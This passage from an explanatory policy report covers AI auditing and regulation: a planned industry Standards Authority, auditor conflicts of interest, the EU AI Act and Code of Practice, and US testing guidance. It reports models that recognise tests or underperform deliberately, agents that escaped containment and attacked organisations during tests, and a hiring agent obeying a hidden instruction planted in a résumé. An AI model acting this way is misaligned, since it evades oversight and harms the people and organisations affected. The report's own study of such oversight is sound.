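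Scorecards have an advantage over audits because they do not need a company's permission, so the Index can also grade companies that refuse to let auditors in. But a company can raise a grade based on published documents by publishing better ones, and only someone inside the company can check whether its staff follow them.

### The planned Standards Authority

If developers pay for audits and choose their own auditors, someone else may have to write the rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work and now chairs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. He based the proposal on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it.

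The leaders of the three main American developers wanted different kinds of oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency with the power to block a release, like the one that regulates aviation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum under American leadership, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three wanted to regulate only the small number of models that could cause a catastrophe.

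Hassabis's idea has progressed furthest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had held several working-group meetings since July, according to Hong Kong outlet etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies went ahead with a plan for a body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays these details from the news site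 The Information. Altman had already argued that the main developers should set up such a body even without government support.

The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also turn the three companies' safety promises into testable requirements, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report that also draws on The Information. That could help with disputes like the one over OpenAI's framework, since "long-range autonomy" would need an agreed definition and test.

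The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. People familiar with the plan doubted that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had the money or technical capacity to test the most advanced models. Hassabis expected that a body able to test them would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, for experts and computing power.

In September the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A claim that it has already launched has circulated online, but no reliable source had confirmed it by early December.

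Without a government behind it, the Authority would have less power over its members than FINRA does. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The reports do not explain what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules, and a developer that disliked a decision might leave. Public promises have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break the promises they made at the White House. The same could apply to a company that publicly promised to follow the Authority's standards, but only until it withdrew the promise.

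### Who pays the auditor

Evaluators need access to the companies they judge, and companies can withdraw it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to unreleased models and free computing. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work at AI companies.

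A more familiar conflict of interest is financial. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Another part of Accenture was already in business with Anthropic, promoting its tools to companies. A critical report could therefore damage a product that Accenture helps to sell. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

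In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If every client paid the same fees, an auditor would need at least seven clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Only twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025, so a specialist auditor would have to work for most of the industry. It could take on other clients, as Accenture does, but would then have to make sure that work did not create a conflict of interest.

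Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave auditors who were independent but less able to find problems. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company but letting recent employees help with narrow technical tasks if the auditor discloses their role. At AAL-3, they also want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

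If all developers paid into a common fund and the Authority assigned the auditors, a company could not choose a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one. The money would still come from the industry, however, so people from outside the industry would need real power on the Authority's board.

Another question is who decides what the public learns. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in India's Financial Express, compares the present situation to a drug company funding a trial, picking the investigators and choosing which results to publish. It accepts that publishing some details would help attackers, and suggests that an independent security expert should decide what to remove. The company could correct factual errors, but the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement would stay in the report.

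### Access, cost and competition

Even an independent auditor with good access may learn less than people expect. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, METR and Redwood had more records than they could analyse reliably. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has also warned that models are becoming harder to evaluate at all because they increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

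These problems are a reason to limit what auditors claim, and perhaps to audit more deeply. An embedded assessor can examine what agents did during ordinary work, when fewer cues indicated a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are very difficult to apply beyond the settings of the test, but he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Both views can be true if several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

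Cost is a more practical objection. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spent $1 billion a year, but 5% of the budget of one that spent $20 million. Large companies also have lawyers and security teams in place. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would spare most small firms, because training such models is expensive. It would not help a small company that found a cheap way to reach the frontier, whose model could be as dangerous as anyone else's. A common fund, with contributions based on company size, would make that company's audit more affordable without making it less thorough.

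Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused three leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to letting those companies decide who writes them. Cohere competes with all three, so it has a stake in the outcome. But the concern is reasonable, because rivals that control access to a market could set requirements that only they can easily meet. Competition authorities may also be suspicious if rivals use a common standard to agree on when to release products.

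Agreeing on how to test whether a model can hack into a bank is much less risky than agreeing to delay all new models for six months. A shared test gives customers more information about each product and leaves companies free to compete, whereas a delay restricts what customers can buy, even if there is a good safety reason for it. Government supervision, published standards and a board that includes people from outside the industry would make it harder to use the Authority against competitors. Brundage and colleagues recommend all three for a body that would oversee auditors. The companies' current plan does not include government supervision, and it is unclear from the available reports whether it includes published standards or outside board members.

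### Recognition outside the United States

If an auditor certified by the Authority examined OpenAI, and OpenAI sent the report to a regulator in Paris, the regulator would not have to accept it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has its own rule on independent outside evaluators, and a certificate from a private American body would not automatically satisfy it.

The regulator might still use the evidence in the report. If the auditor had recorded which model it tested, with what tools and for how long, European officials could apply their own view of acceptable risk to the results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues for something like this, in which capable national institutes would share methods and recognise one another's evidence. OpenAI also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria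 that assessors can use in different countries, and it takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

Such criteria could save a developer from answering the same questions in a different form for every government. They would not by themselves make an auditor trustworthy, and OpenAI would be helping to write the criteria for its own assessment. Under the CB scheme for electrical goods, certifiers accept one another's reports partly because they also assess one another's competence. The Authority could similarly let foreign experts inspect its auditors. These experts could sometimes repeat part of an audit with the same access the auditors had, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for checking auditors' work.

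Repeating an audit would be difficult because the evidence would include trade secrets and perhaps information that matters to national security, and export controls may prevent foreign citizens from seeing some of it. A French inspector, for example, might be able to confirm that an American auditor had followed the right steps but not be allowed to see what the auditor found.

Brundage and colleagues think an oversight body could earn trust abroad if several governments endorsed its standards and could appoint and remove its board members. It would also need varied funding, and might have to adapt its standards to each jurisdiction. By these criteria the planned Authority starts from a weak position, with three American companies behind it and no government. Adding foreign governments would strengthen its claim to be neutral, but the companies would have to give up some control.

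Altman's proposal for an international forum relies more on pressure. Axios reports that the forum would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. A country without its own frontier developers might accept those terms despite doubts about the audits, because it needs the models. Some countries would probably resist. In October, experts in India urged the country to build its own safety framework instead of copying the American companies' pact, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026).

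Chinese developers would be the hardest to include. Brundage and colleagues note that China produces many frontier systems but has less independent assessment than the United States. Chinese companies would also have little reason to open their records to a body run by three American competitors. An auditor acceptable to both countries would need backing from both governments, and probably much deeper access than any company has yet allowed.

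## The European Union's rules and standards

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer could leave the planned Standards Authority, but it could avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers. The Act has separate rules for models and applications.

| | Frontier model | Hiring tool |
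| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply | The developer | The vendor, with some duties for the employer |
| When the duties begin | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Detailed guidance | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Harmonised standards, which are late |
| Who tests | The developer and usually an outside evaluator | The vendor |
| Who enforces the rules | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Usually a national authority |
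| Maximum fine for most breaches | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, but whichever is lower for small firms |

The strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and warned that the threshold could catch hundreds of models within a few years.

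### What the Code asks of developers

The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes in more detail how developers can do this. Developers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others must show this in another way.

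The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. A developer must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each danger, the developer describes how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

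Developers who follow the Code must do more to look for unfamiliar dangers and estimate the probability of harm than under the company frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues examined in 2025. However, they can still give that estimate as a word such as "moderate".

Under the Code, each developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk, mostly as measurable levels of model ability, and has to justify them to the AI Office. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if it enables 30% of novices to complete a simulated biological task. If 11 of 50 novices (22%) succeed in a trial, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 33%. The developer should not treat the model as below the limit until it has run a larger trial.

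Another developer could set its limit at 50% and still follow the Code, so the Code has not produced the shared thresholds that ministers wanted in Seoul. The main advance since Seoul is that a regulator now sees each company's reasoning and can challenge it.

### Three tests of a good evaluation

Developers run quick, often automated tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. The full assessment must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code's example methods include red-teaming and human uplift studies, which the Network's July 2026 guidance leaves out. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and guard against models that deliberately underperform.

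Evaluations in the full assessment need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements would apply, for example, to a developer's test of whether its model can break into a simulated hospital network.

Internal validity means the result is accurate within the simulation. The developer would need enough tasks and repeated runs, and would have to make sure the model had not seen the solutions in training.

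External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. The developer could document how the simulation differs from a real hospital, for example if nobody in it is watching for intruders.

Reproducibility means that someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. It may be the hardest of the three to achieve, given the trouble Singapore and Korea had matching some of their results.

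Improving one kind of validity can make another harder to achieve. For example, making a simulated hospital more realistic adds parts that another laboratory might set up differently, which makes the test harder to repeat. If a test is too dangerous to publish, the Code lets the developer show reproducibility by giving the data and code securely to the AI Office. The Office could then repeat the test itself if it had the staff.

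### When a developer needs outsiders

Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It must score no higher than that model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no real risk, and it must have no materially different way of causing harm. The second is for a developer that searches early but finds no suitable evaluator. That developer must count the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

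Outside evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, but the Code does not specify what share of an evaluator's income would create dependence. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model, but this does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example and OpenAI may also have relied on other evaluators.

After releasing a model, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

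The AI Office receives a report on each model, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples would help officials notice, for example, that a grader had marked correct answers as wrong. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

### The Commission's powers

Developers had a year to adjust to these duties before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission (2026) says it will use these powers where talks with a developer are not enough. For models already on sale before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land.

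The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The limit is proportionally higher for smaller developers. One with a turnover of €50 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

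The power to obtain access may matter as much as the fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to turn off logging that would show what they were testing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's embedded assessors do not have employee-level access.

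The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before it has finished investigating.

According to both the Commission's description of its powers and the July regulation, the AI Office can restrict models from the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that it cannot. He also argued, more plausibly, that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet.

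The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers. Before enforcement began, it told Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the safety unit. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, which also works with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

Access to models used to depend on the companies' goodwill. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission a new cybersecurity model, while the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after several meetings with the company. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing Mythos in September, five months after Anthropic announced it, but had OpenAI's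 GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

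By then the AI Office had a more urgent problem. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains that a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access.

The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public. Both accounts can be true, because the Code requires developers to report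 to the Commission's AI Office, not to Parliament.

In October, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how they had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December.

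Formal proceedings, which could lead to a fine, would be a further step after the October questions, though some newspapers had already called those questions an investigation. The Commission would have to send each company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It could also close the case without a penalty.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The companies' main defence would probably be that the Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the models got into real systems by accident, so it is unclear whether this counts as such testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

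The Commission has suggested two answers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes one official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

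The first answer leaves a gap because developers must take precautions before an escape to prevent it. If the Act did not yet apply, the Commission would struggle to argue that weak precautions breached the Act. Two developers could test equally dangerous models with equally poor containment, and only the one whose model escaped would face a penalty. If internal use counted, the Commission could act against both, but the Act could then also cover a great deal of ordinary laboratory work, which the exemption seems designed to prevent.

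The Act can be read as either covering or excluding unreleased models. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and the Code's signatories promise to manage risk before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. A company could therefore argue that Article 55 does not apply to unreleased models.

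Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents one by one does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world. His concern is reasonable, but the EU's courts may have to decide whether the present text meets it.

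### The hiring tool's duties

The Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high risk. It makes exceptions for some minor tasks, such as converting résumés to a standard format, but not for tools that profile people. A tool that scores applicants would almost certainly count as high risk. From 2 December 2027, its vendor will have to:

- identify and reduce risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the tool is in use
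- check that its data suit the people and places where employers will use the tool, and look for bias
- write technical documentation and make the tool keep automatic records
- give employers clear instructions, including the tool's known limits
- design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its output and overrule it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

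The employer must also follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. European laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

The vendor needs some information that only the model's developer has. The Act therefore requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a special channel for those companies' complaints about developers. If a frontier developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool.

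Before selling the tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment. The Act lets vendors of recruitment software do this themselves. The vendor checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool, and registers the tool in an EU database. The Act requires an outside body to carry out the assessment only in limited cases, such as for some biometric systems.

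A CE mark on a hiring tool will be the vendor's own statement that the tool complies with the EU's AI Act, and an employer would find it hard to check the vendor's bias test. A national authority can ask for the evidence later, perhaps after an applicant complains. New York City already requires an independent bias audit, so its law is stricter than the Act on this point.

If the vendor makes a substantial change that it did not plan for in the original assessment, it has to assess the tool again. Replacing the underlying model could well count as such a change, since it can alter which applicants the tool favours.

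### Why the standards are late

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure or a method. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. A vendor that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why.

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. CENELEC covers electrical technology and CEN covers most other fields. They have a joint committee on AI. Their members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and some neighbours, including Britain. American and Chinese bodies have no vote, although foreign companies can send experts through their European offices.

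The process begins when the Commission requests a standard. Experts on the committee write a draft, the national bodies comment and vote on it, and the committee revises it. The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the law's requirements. The presumption of compliance begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That was a short time for a new subject, and lawmakers did not finish the Act until 2024. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard concerns how an organisation manages its own AI risks, while the Act protects the people a product affects. Engineers also had to turn fundamental rights into requirements that a company could check, which raised political and legal questions as well as technical ones.

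In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, including letting some drafts skip a final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. But the measures give national bodies fewer chances to object to a text that will have legal effect.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, before the standards would be ready. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal linked the delay to the readiness of standards and of the bodies that would assess products.

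The amendment that came into force in summer 2026 delayed the date for applications such as the hiring tool by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the date for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The delay did not affect the rules for frontier models.

Vendors had a fair complaint, since without standards they would have had to guess what an authority would accept. But the delay also disadvantages applicants. The Act generally exempts tools already on sale when the high-risk rules begin, until their design changes significantly, so vendors now have 16 more months to sell tools that may stay outside those rules for years. If the standards are still not ready by late 2027, the Commission can write its own technical specifications instead.

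### Will EU rules become the world's default?

European officials have long hoped for the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because that is simpler than making a separate product for Europe. The Code's drafters described its safety chapter as the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

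The case is strongest for frontier models. A developer typically sells the same model in many countries, so once it has tested the model for the AI Office, it can use the results elsewhere at little extra cost. Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code. The Code has also had some influence on testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cites the Code's three tests of validity.

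But signing the Code is weak evidence that a company has changed its practices. Several signatories had already promised at Seoul, a year before the Code existed, to publish safety frameworks. It would be better evidence if a company adopted a practice worldwide that it would not otherwise have chosen. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which suggests that 20 days of outside testing is not yet normal, even for a signatory.

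Charnock and colleagues point out that Illinois requires large developers to have an annual independent audit of their compliance. The Code requires outsiders to test models but does not require such an audit, so a developer that wanted to use one procedure in both Illinois and the EU would have to go beyond the Code.

The Brussels effect is likely to be weaker for applications. A hiring vendor can easily use different prompts, cut-off scores and test data in each country, and may have to because discrimination laws differ. Other countries also have little to copy until the European standards are finished.

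American opposition makes the outcome less certain. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension. The US government cannot exempt those companies from EU law, but it could make enforcement more costly for Europe, for instance through trade measures. The EU has no leading frontier developer, so nearly every major case will involve a foreign company. Avoiding such cases would give foreign developers less reason to follow the Code closely, but pursuing them might lead some to release models later in Europe or not at all.

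### Test results from other countries

A developer can already use foreign evidence under the Code, which does not require outside evaluators to be based in the EU. An American non-profit could test a model in California, and the developer could include the findings in its report to the AI Office. The Office would not have to agree with the findings and could run its own evaluation. Under the Code, developers may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

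Developers must normally give the AI Office unredacted reports, but they can remove material if national security laws require it. If an American government institute used classified information to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, European officials might therefore learn little more than that the test took place.

The hiring tool's vendor assesses itself, so it can put a New York auditor's report in its technical documentation. The report would help only to the extent that the test suited European applicants. A comparison of names typical of Black and white Americans would reveal little about how the tool treated a French applicant with an Algerian name. The vendor could keep the auditor's method but would need new résumés, as Asenion did for Singapore.

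Where the Act requires an assessment by an outside body, a body in another country can carry it out only if the EU has an agreement with that country. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998 for some products, including telecommunications equipment, but it does not cover AI. Extending it to AI would be difficult before Europe has finished its standards, because American laboratories would not yet know what to test.

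## United States guidance and state laws

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies advise developers on how to test and contain their models, but the binding safety rules for frontier developers come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### The federal testing centre

The American member of the Network began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it". By mid-October 2026 the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

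NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries, including checking them for hidden backdoors. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

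The centre could test the two Chinese models without asking their developers, but it needs an American company's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Other countries' institutes could also download the Chinese models and check the centre's results. This would be worth doing because the centre's duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", so foreign readers may doubt its findings about America's competitors.

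### What "Super Intelligence" means

SI stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other documents, except statutes. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which reproduces the order, reports that the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

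The order defines "Super Intelligence" by borrowing the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. This includes spam filters and the hiring tool. The definition is much broader than the usual industry meaning of "superintelligence", which is a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

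Federal agencies have used both "superintelligence" and "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a Department of Energy announcement of awards for "Super Intelligence for science" that listed twelve projects, half of them with "AI" in their titles. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to do the same.

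For now, the change mostly means that readers have to translate between terms. Those who know that an "SI agent" in an American document is an "AI agent" in the Network's guidance can still compare the two. Laws may become easier to misread, though. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that his proposal covers systems that match or exceed human abilities. A reader who takes "superintelligence" to mean all AI could wrongly think the ban would include spam filters.

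A new legal definition would matter more than a new name. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition that reflects what frontier systems can do. If Congress limited the term to highly capable models, American guidance on SI might no longer cover ordinary hiring tools, but ISO's standards on AI still would.

### Guidance on testing

CAISI's most influential document so far is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary best practices for automated benchmark tests. The centre released a draft for public comment in early 2026, and by July the Network had used it as the basis for its own guidance, which is also voluntary.

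According to NIST, a companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to interpret their results. Suppose an AI model answers the same 40 of 50 questions correctly every time. An evaluator who asks each question ten times knows the model's score on those 50 questions exactly. But if the questions are a sample of a wider subject, the margin of error for the model's score on that subject is still about 11 percentage points, because repeating questions does not make the sample larger. Two institutes could therefore correctly report very different margins of error for the same answers.

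CAISSI has since drafted advice on measuring uplift and will take comments until 22 February 2027. The Network left uplift studies out of its July guidance, so another American draft could become the starting point for an international text.

NIST is also launching a sequestered testbed, an environment in which researchers can evaluate AI on data that developers have not seen. This makes a high score less likely to come from memorised answers. However, outsiders cannot judge whether hidden questions measure what they should. Independent experts could inspect the questions, but NIST would have to trust those experts to keep them secret. Foreign institutes could get more comparable results by using the same questions, if NIST let them and they were willing to rely on an American host.

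Most of this work concerns models, but some of it bears on applications. CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI for a government platform called USAi. A vendor that ignores voluntary tests could therefore lose a large customer. NIST also has an initiative to help AI agents act securely on behalf of users and work with other systems. For example, a company whose hiring agent arranges interviews with applicants' own agents would need its agent to do both.

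In September, two members of Congress announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

### When an agent breaks the rules

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review, they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under the practices, organisations should expect agents to find weaknesses, keep evidence of what happened, restart only after checking that containment works, and tell the people affected.

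The agencies also defined an "SI control incident", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Suppose a hiring agent emails applicants' details to a stranger. If it was following a hidden instruction in a résumé, the agencies would treat the incident as an ordinary cyberattack, because the action was instructed. If it had no such instruction, this would be a control incident. A filter against malicious instructions would help with the first problem but not the second.

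National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, although the agencies did not write them as legal guidance. For example, an insurer could ask about them before covering a developer.

The administration has been less open about how it identifies frontier models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a June executive order directs the NSA to use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify for a voluntary scheme. A secret test would be harder for developers to game, but other countries could not repeat it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the White House shared draft standards with developers in July but had not published them by the end of the month.

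The government uses legal restrictions as well as persuasion. Lau and colleagues also report that it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them in the middle of the year. A developer that knows the government can restrict its sales may feel less free to refuse a voluntary request.

### The White House pledge

On the day he renamed AI, Trump signed an accord with six company heads and executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that each frontier developer should have:

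- controls on its models' abilities and behaviour, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

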